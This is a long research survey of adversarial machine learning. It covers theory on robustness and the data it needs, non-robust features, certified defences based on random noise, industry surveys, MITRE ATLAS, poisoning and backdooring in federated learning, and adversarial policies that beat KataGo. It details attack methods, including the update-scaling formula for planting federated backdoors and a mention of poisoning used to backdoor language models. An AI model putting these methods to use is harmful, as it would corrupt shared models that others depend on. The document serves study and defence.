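In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that a learner can have enough examples for high accuracy but far too few for robustness. Suppose each example has 10,000 inputs, and each input averages either +1 or −1 in one category and the opposite value in the other. In a single example, each input differs from its average by random noise with a typical size of 6.

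A learner uses the values of one example as the weights of a linear scorer. A new example from the same category scores about 10,000, give or take 3,700, so the scorer is wrong less than 1% of the time. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 48,500. An attacker who can change each of an example's values by 0.25 can lower its score by a quarter of that total, about 12,100, which is enough to get a typical example misclassified. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, much of the noise cancels, the absolute weights add up to about 10,200, and the same attack lowers the score by only 2,600.

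Schmidt and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input features and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Quadrupling the number of features doubles the number of examples needed, and no learning algorithm can do much better on this kind of data. When every feature is either +1 or −1, however, a classifier that rounds its inputs can be robust after training on a single example. This fits the unusually good results on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

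On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 97% of its training images but only 47% of the test images, which it had not seen before. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly (the paper labels this figure "test error", but it must be accuracy).

Adding training images may not close this gap quickly, because adversarial training covers only the area around each image. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a formula for this coverage when the data lie on a sphere. If the sphere has 100 dimensions and the attacker can move a point by up to the sphere's radius, the areas around a trillion training examples cover less than a billionth of a billionth of the region the attacker can reach.

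Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) divides the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and answers that change when the input changes slightly. Checking whether an answer changes doesn't require the correct label. Training on unlabelled pictures improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that extra data can reduce a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

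### Robustness against accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the most accurate classifier can differ from the most robust one, even in a fairly simple setting. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one input equals the label 90% of the time. Another 400 inputs each average 0.15 times the label, with random noise of typical size 1. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but a classifier that adds all 400 is right 99.9% of the time.

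An attacker who can change each input by 0.3 turns those averages from 0.15 to −0.15, and the classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack, because a change of 0.3 can't turn +1 into a negative number. More data can't remove the need to choose between the two classifiers, because the designer would face the same choice even knowing every probability exactly. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a milder example, in which the best ordinary classifier is 94.4% accurate and a fully robust one is 88.0% accurate.

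Experiments often show the same pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller changes to an image were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, the largest change to any pixel needed to fool a model falls from about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to about 0.016 at 80%. These were different models, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy any one of them would lose if it were made more robust. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to a direct test, and it did lose accuracy on unaltered images.

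Making a model more robust does not always make it less accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), an overview, reports that robustness training may raise accuracy when the dataset is small and is likely to lower it when the dataset is large. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile. The proofs establish that accuracy and robustness can conflict, and the experiments show that they often do with current methods, but neither shows that the conflict is unavoidable for the categories people use, such as cats and dogs.

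### Useful patterns that people don't see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary networks learn patterns that really do predict the label, but that a small change can reverse. They call any number computed from the input a feature. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, and features scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a feature $f$ is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

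and robustly useful if it still points the right way after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In the example with 401 inputs, each weak input has an average agreement with the label of about 0.15, which the attacker can turn into −0.15. Each weak input is therefore useful but not robust. The strong input has an agreement of 0.8, which the attacker can reduce only to 0.5.

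Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether a network could learn to classify real pictures from non-robust features alone. On CIFAR-10 the experiment went as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. They gave each training picture a wrong target label. In one version they chose it at random, and in the other they always chose the next category in the list, so that every picture of a given animal got the same wrong label.
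3. They altered each picture with 100 steps of PGD until the network tended to give it the target label. The change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, which is about two brightness steps per value if spread evenly.
4. They labelled the altered picture with its target. To a person, the new training set looked like the old one with wrong labels.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures only.
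6. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on nine groups of animals from ImageNet, with a budget of 3. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next category as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

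Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible animals would have named the wrong category nearly every time. The altered pictures must have contained something else that was associated with the target label and also appeared in ordinary pictures of that category.

In another experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they changed another randomly chosen picture until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way, then gave the changed picture the first one's label. An ordinary network trained on these CIFAR-10 pictures was 85.4% accurate on unaltered images and 48.2% accurate under attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original pictures gave 95.3% and 4.5%. When they made the pictures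 with an ordinary network instead of an adversarially trained one, training on them produced almost no robustness. This suggests that a good part of the weakness comes from the data, though adversarial training was still much better, at 82.5% accuracy under the same attack.

The explanation also accounts for transferability, since different networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled pictures. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

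Published replies narrowed the claim. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that didn't transfer to other models, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Some adversarial examples are therefore faults of a particular model, and Ilyas and colleagues accepted that other causes may exist. Goh showed that a little of the accuracy in the random-label version could come from robust features that leaked into the altered pictures. This objection doesn't affect the next-category version, where such features indicate the wrong category. Goh also noted that the formal definition allows a non-robust feature to be a mixture of a robust feature and a useless one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that networks trained on such mixtures would not have done well on ordinary pictures, but conceded that their definition doesn't fully match the idea.

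These features may not be invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes a study in which people guessed the labels computers would give adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them. The paper still concludes that the features are real predictors that people, for whatever reason, fail to recognise.

### Which explanations have lasted

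The general reviews of 2017 and 2018 came too early to assess most of this work, and Yuan and colleagues considered the question unsettled. The linear explanation was still one of the dominant hypotheses in 2019, according to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, but support for it as a complete account has since declined. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a later overview, accepts the conflict between robustness and accuracy as a finding of multiple studies. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* says that researchers still debate the role of non-robust features, but calls the idea a crucial foundation for later work. The relabelling experiment is probably the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it confirmed a surprising prediction on real pictures, whereas the theorems about geometry, data and accuracy apply to artificial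 data.

Recent work has proposed other explanations, but the question remains open. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. The vulnerability would then come partly from how networks store what they learn. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the conflict between robustness and accuracy to shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label only under the conditions in the training data. It recommends that models learn causes instead, but its argument concerns changed conditions, not deliberate attacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that geometry alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples.

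None of these theories gives a reliable estimate of how robust a larger model with more data could become. Schmidt and colleagues' formula shows how the need for data grows in their artificial example, but nobody knows the corresponding numbers for photographs.

### Guarantees from random noise

A defender can get a guarantee without knowing which explanation is right. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved a method that Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, and has an ordinary classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change with a Euclidean length below

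$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two $\Phi^{-1}$ values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Altering the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. The proof is based on the most vulnerable classifier, which has a straight boundary at right angles to that direction. After a change of length $r$, its probability of giving the original label is $\Phi(1.28 - r/0.5)$, where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This falls to one half when $r$ is 0.64. Any other classifier that starts at 90% is at least as likely to give the original label after the same change. For a linear scorer the guarantee is exact, and in the 1,000-input example the guaranteed distance matches DeepFool's 0.47.

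The defender can only estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to calculate the guarantee, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. The chance that the stated radius was too large was at most 0.1%. Classifying an image without calculating a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. They trained the underlying classifier on noisy pictures because a classifier trained only on clean ones might not recognise noisy ones.

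On 500 ImageNet photographs, the smoothed classifier gave a correct answer with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 for 49%, at least 1 for 37%, and at least 3 for 12%. Unlike the robust accuracies on leaderboards, these shares can't fall when someone invents a better attack. More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more detail, so accuracy on unaltered photographs was 67% at the best noise level for a radius of 0.5 and 44% at the best level for a radius of 3.

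The guarantee covers only changes of limited Euclidean length, so it doesn't help much against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, shifting every value by one brightness step produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.5, which is outside a radius of 1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, along with several negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

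## Reports from deployed systems and from practitioners

The guarantees from random noise, like most of the experiments before them, assume an attacker who changes an input only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would be limited to changes nobody would notice, and found no compelling example.

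### Attackers with more freedom

The attackers they could imagine faced other constraints:

- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past copyright detection and keep the fight watchable, but the viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write everything else from scratch.
- A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards don't find suspicious.
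- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything at all.

None of these attackers has to start from a randomly chosen input and stay close to it, yet well over fifty recent papers on defences assumed an attacker who does. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may go on for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change can still make a visible one.

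Many of these papers used the example of a doctored stop sign. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works from every distance and angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind can blow signs over.

An attacker who can submit any input may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", which relies on the model's ordinary mistakes. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unaltered pictures, compared with 4.8% for an ordinary network. Someone sending random pictures would need about 8 on average to find an error in the defended network and about 21 in the ordinary one, so the defence makes this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues also drew a line at a random angle across MNIST digits, and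 the best defended MNIST network of the time typically made a mistake within six tries.

### The case for a small budget

One reply is that a small perturbation budget makes a clear test even if no attacker keeps to it, because a slightly altered picture keeps its correct label and nobody has to check it by hand. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small budget as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. So far it hasn't, because the most successful defences train models directly against the stated budget and seem to give little protection against other changes.

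Goodfellow co-wrote both papers and disagrees with part of the later one. He argues that ordinary test accuracy assumes there is never an attacker, while robust accuracy assumes there always is one, and that a designer should estimate how often attacks will happen. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cost 7.9 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. If an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, it gained 45.8 points on attacked ones. When a share $p$ of the inputs comes from attackers, the defence is worthwhile if

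$$45.8\,p > 7.9\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ has to be above about 15%. For another defended model, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow put the threshold at 7.1%. Both figures treat all errors as equally costly, and a designer who expects attacks to do more damage than ordinary mistakes would accept a lower threshold.

The reply justifies using small attack budgets in basic research, and a model that fails such an easy test is clearly fragile. But passing the test doesn't show that a product using the model is secure.

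### What organisations said

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed whoever built the models and whoever was responsible for security at 28 organisations. They asked which of eleven attacks would affect the organisation most. Poisoning was the answer ten times, model stealing six times and adversarial examples only twice. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because these organisations didn't make things like cars or drones.

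Most of the organisations were unprepared. Only five reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Some security analysts assumed that popular programming tools already protected against these attacks. One analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box."

The figures contain some errors. The answers about the worst attack add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could give only one. The introduction reports that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools, but the findings report 22 of 25, excluding three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. Both figures are nearly nine in ten. A more serious limitation is that 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields and none was a startup, so the average company may have been even less prepared.

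Another study, by Boenisch and colleagues, had similar results. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that almost two thirds of the practitioners in that study rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks they were asked about.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of an AI system. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five of them described attacks on machine learning. Of the rest, six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as a botnet, and nine gave too little detail to interpret.

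Three of those five were cases of evasion. In one, job applicants flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two evasion cases concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the practitioners doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The remaining two were cases of poisoning, one of them described only vaguely. In the other, people helping to build the system stalled or sabotaged the work. They were a partner company's employees who were labelling training data and feared that automation would replace them.

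In a manual black-box attack that another practitioner had seen, users tried different comments to learn what triggered a spam and abuse filter, then shared their findings with each other.

Surveys like these can't count attacks that nobody noticed. A competitor who copies a model through ordinary-looking queries may leave no sign that an engineer would recognise. Practitioners may also mistake accidents for attacks, as with the vehicles, and their stated fears are uncertain evidence too. Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

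### What outsiders can reach

A more reliable question is what access a company gives outsiders, because an engineer can answer it without having detected an attack. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey of 271 practitioners, conducted between April and July 2023, that included this question. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both inspect the model and send it inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. The share who said that outsiders could send the model inputs, whether or not they could also inspect it, was 34.6%.

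The survey also compared the number of queries that companies allowed with the number that published black-box evasion attacks needed:

| Queries | Practitioners who allowed this many | Attack papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

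The other 19.1% didn't answer. Most of the attack papers therefore assumed a number of queries that few companies set as their limit. The 6,400-query attack on MetaMind described earlier would have been possible against between 17% and 24% of these systems. But an attacker whose examples transfer from a substitute model may need to submit only one input.

Poisoning research showed a similar mismatch. An earlier survey covered 16 poisoning papers, and the attacks in 13 of them altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of the practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. However, Souly and colleagues later planted backdoors in language models by poisoning a tiny fraction of the training text, so practitioners who use less public data may still be exposed. Also, 48.1% of the practitioners adapted models that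 somebody else had trained, which could already contain a backdoor.

These percentages measure access, not successful attacks. They are shares of all 271 participants, with anyone who skipped a question counted as not exposed, so they are probably too low. The sample came mostly from Europe and North America, and its margin of error is about six percentage points. Practitioners could also report only the routes into their systems that they knew about.

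### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why companies haven't prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

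Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages, which were left for experts to judge. These pages had therefore evaded the model, but not necessarily the company's whole system. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

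The sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page that a skilled attacker had got the detector to classify confidently as harmless. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks still cause trouble for a modern detector, but weak evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. Apruzzese and colleagues admit in their presentation that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

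They explain the preference for simple tactics partly by how companies build their systems. Facebook's spam detection, for example, had several layers that combined machine learning with other methods. The first layers were meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. The system also didn't respond immediately, which makes it hard for a spammer to tell which change worked, whereas the boundary attack and its successors need a clear answer to every query.

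In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their own expertise. The winning team was the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much human time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers accepted at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning, and only three gave a cost in money.

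Later papers have repeated the conclusion without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues in stating that there are no known gradient attacks on network intrusion detection systems. It adds that outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients or easily query it, which is a plausible explanation.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks a malware detector by using gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but notes that a real attacker could instead try changes at random and keep the best. Even if attackers do this, gradient attacks can still reveal weaknesses that they would find, though random search would probably need more attempts.

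### Documented cases and MITRE ATLAS

Simple tactics were enough in the well-known case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users with no special access sent it offensive messages, it began to post offensive messages itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's fame may explain why so many organisations named poisoning as their main worry. But it is unclear from the posts alone whether the messages changed what Tay had learned or Tay was just repeating them.

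In 2019 security researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector. They added text from a harmless program to malicious files, and the detector then accepted many of them as safe. The 1,000-input example describes the same idea, adding harmless features to a file. The researchers had to study the product closely, but their changes to the files didn't have to be invisible. Their work proved that the product had a weakness but didn't show whether criminals had exploited it.

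Kumar and colleagues wanted security staff to have a searchable catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems, like the one that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps for ordinary computer intrusions. MITRE now runs such a catalogue, called ATLAS, which it says draws on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in ATLAS as of September 2025. MITRE also began to grade the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. By these definitions, the Cylance bypass alone would count as a demonstration. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a page by a security training company, describes ATLAS as having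 68 "real-world" case studies without making this distinction.

The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE (2026) reported in May that one project had helped to add more than 20 case studies and 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and had extended the coverage of language models and AI agents. This growth doesn't show that attacks have become more common, because MITRE was deliberately expanding the catalogue. The catalogue also includes only cases that somebody noticed and was willing to disclose. The cases can't be turned into a rate of attack, because no one knows how many systems were in use without being attacked.

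### Has research moved closer to practice?

*Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* is a 2024 review written for the UK government by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast. They selected 415 documents, including 323 academic papers, from about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023. They concluded that academics mostly tested attacks in laboratories under unrealistic threat models. About 60% of the papers used white-box attacks, and 25% assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. Most considered only image recognition.

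The Belfast team found no study that tested a defence in real use. A handful came closest, using realistic test systems or simulators. The team also found no evidence that anyone had deployed the academic defences, though a company might use one without saying so publicly.

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues' selection of papers probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. They favoured leading conferences and journals, which they say expect theoretical contributions more than practical ones. Their search terms included "white-box attacks" and "black-box attacks", so the 60% depends partly on the search. By Kerckhoffs' principle, a white-box test can also be useful even when no real attacker has that much access.

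Since then, some researchers have moved closer to practice by testing commercial products, as in the 2025 malware study. It is harder to tell whether companies now protect their models better, because the surveys from 2020 to 2023 used different questions with different groups, so differences between their results don't show a trend. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes new interviews with industry professionals, inspired partly by those of Kumar and colleagues, but it too relies on the older surveys for its account of how little practitioners know.

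Companies and academics are also working together on how to report attacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve compromised AI agents, has contributors from universities, IBM, Microsoft's security response centre and other organisations.

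## Experiments on systems of several learners

In federated learning, one dishonest member can outweigh many honest ones. Suppose ten hospitals train a shared diagnostic model, and in one round nine send an update of 1.0 for some parameter while the tenth sends −20. A server that averages the updates gets (9 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. A server that takes the median instead gets 1.0.

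### Averages and robust aggregation

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average can tolerate even one Byzantine participant. If ten hospitals average their values and one knows what the others will send, it can choose the result exactly. When the other nine values add up to 9, for example, it can make the average −5 by sending −59.

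A real update has one number for every parameter, often millions. The server could take the median of each number separately, or it could look for one update that seems trustworthy as a whole. One natural rule is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding members can defeat it. Suppose eight hospitals send 1.0 and the other two send −20 and −1.33. The total squared distance is about 446 for 1.0 but only 392 for −1.33, which is closer to −20, so the server picks −1.33.

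Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, ignores the most distant updates. If at most $f$ of $n$ members are dishonest, it gives each update $V_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains only the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score. With ten hospitals and two of them dishonest, each score covers the six nearest updates. An update of 1.0 scores zero and −1.33 scores about 33, so the collusion fails.

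The proof that Krum works requires $2f+2<n$, which allows up to three dishonest members out of ten. It also requires honest updates to be similar. If two of ten members are dishonest, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. Honest members can reduce random error by using more data for each update. But honest updates from hospitals with different kinds of patients would still differ, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

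Krum also discards every update except one. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum's criterion, reached 86.2%. Engineers therefore tended to prefer Multi-Krum, although nobody proved it robust until 2026 (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, *Byzantine Machine Learning*).

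### Planting a backdoor in a shared model

A member may instead want to plant a backdoor in the shared model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that simply training on doctored data works poorly, because averaging cancels most of the attacker's contribution. They therefore had the attacker enlarge its update to compensate. The server computes the new model as

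$$G' = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (L_i - G)$$

where $G$ is the current model, $L_i$ is the model that participant $i$ sends back, $n$ is the total number of participants and $\eta$ is a rate set by the server. An attacker who wants the result to be $X$ submits

$$\frac{n}{\eta}(X-G) + G$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, $n$ was 100 and $\eta$ was 1. To move a parameter from 2.0 to 2.3, the attacker multiplies the difference of 0.3 by 100, adds the resulting 30 to 2.0, and submits 32.0. The server divides the change of 30 by 100 and adds 0.3 to the parameter. The result is approximate because the honest participants also send changes, but those nearly cancel out towards the end of training.

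The researchers made the shared model label certain cars as birds, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall. Such a backdoor works on unaltered pictures. One attacker taking part in one round raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without affecting its ordinary accuracy, though the backdoor then gradually faded. The evidence from images is limited, because the test used only rotated and cropped versions of three pictures for each backdoor.

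They also trained a model to predict the next word in posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, and made it complete chosen sentences with chosen words, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Controlling eight users was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. The paper's introduction says that ordinary data poisoning would need 400 users to reach that accuracy, but its results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000.

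A server could try to reject unusual updates, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the attacker's model both to carry the backdoor and to look ordinary. Many federated systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects participants' privacy by letting the server see only the combined update. The server therefore cannot inspect individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that Krum makes their attack stronger, which is plausible because a malicious update that Krum selects is not averaged with the others.

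Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, try to use the fact that backdoors fade. In their system, the owner of a model randomly picks one outside trainer at a time and sometimes checks the trainer's work. Suppose a tenth of the trainers are malicious and a backdoor takes five malicious steps. If honest steps leave the attacker's progress intact, the attacker needs 50 training steps on average. If every honest step erases that progress, the attacker needs five malicious steps in a row, which takes about 111,000 steps on average. Real training presumably falls between these two cases.

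In Seddik and colleagues' experiments, checking 10% of the steps greatly reduced the backdoor's success without making the model less useful. The defence also depends on the attacker not knowing when training will end. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew could poison the last few steps, leaving no time for the backdoor to fade.

### How many members can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on poisoning federated learning assumed far too many malicious participants. Earlier papers on untargeted poisoning, which is meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were malicious. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost more than $6 billion.

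They consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit when the attacker has to break into each device and change its updates, and 0.1% when the attacker only has to tamper with its data. The table gives the accuracy of models trained by plain averaging, without any defence, under attacks of these sizes.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of participants | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of participants |
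|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging "highly robust" based on such results. That is generous, since poisoned updates lowered the accuracy of two of the models by 9 or 10 percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant for a commercial service.

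Their case for simple defences is stronger. One of these, norm bounding, shrinks any update longer than a set limit. With a limit of 2 in the hospital example, the update of −20 becomes −2 and the average is 0.7, which at least has the right sign. With defences like this, attacks by 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most of the tests.

For small groups of organisations, such as the ten hospitals, they found data poisoning completely ineffective. They also think poisoned updates are unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software, but they did not test this argument about incentives. A contract may discourage a hostile hospital from sending poisoned updates, but the hospital could still send them.

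The study does little to weaken the backdoor result. It tested only untargeted poisoning, and the eight Reddit users were 0.01% of the participants, exactly the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic. On a service with a billion users, though, that share would be 100,000 phones.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-tested both kinds of attack on images, text and tables, under conditions meant to resemble real use. Participants had different data, computing power and connections, and the server picked them at random. Several attacks that had looked strong became unreliable or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy. Success also depended much more on the dataset. They concluded that idealised tests often overstate the risk.

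One of its arguments against the earlier tests overstates how unlikely a sustained attack is. The paper calculates that if the server picks a tenth of the participants in each round, an attack lasting five rounds has a 0.001% chance of happening, which it calls "almost impossible". But that is the chance that one particular participant is picked in all five rounds. An attacker who controls ten of 100 participants has about a 67% chance of having at least one picked in any given round, and about a 13% chance of having at least one picked in each of five consecutive rounds.

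Chen and colleagues also list 14 software platforms for federated learning. Only three offer protection against malicious updates, and all three include Krum. Omitting this protection is less negligent than it may seem if the risk is as modest as these re-tests suggest, but the platforms' users are relying on attackers being few.

### Winning by behaving strangely

The attackers described so far corrupted a shared model. In a competition, a member can also attack a rival's trained model by making legal moves against it. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated contests between humanoid robots. They kept the victim's model fixed and trained an opponent against it by trial and error, rewarding the opponent for winning. This required many games against the victim but no access to its parameters.

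The resulting opponents won reliably after less than 3% of the training their victims had received, but they did not play well in any ordinary sense. In one game, the victim had to run past a blocker. The adversarial blocker collapsed on the ground and moved its limbs oddly, and the victim fell over. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the victim, the victim did much better. The blocker's body position had evidently worked like an adversarial example, although nobody had altered the victim's input directly.

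These victims were not especially strong, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their first attack got KataGo to end games too early under a strict scoring rule, and critics objected that human players would have scored those games differently. A later attack won without relying on that rule. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then gradually surrounds KataGo's ring, and KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the adversary. Human experts could learn the attack and use it without a computer.

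KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from such games. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and the other used a different type of network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still beat all three, winning 91% of games against the version trained on positions. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same encirclement. The re-tests of image defences had produced similar results, but results in Go are harder to dispute because the rules decide who won.

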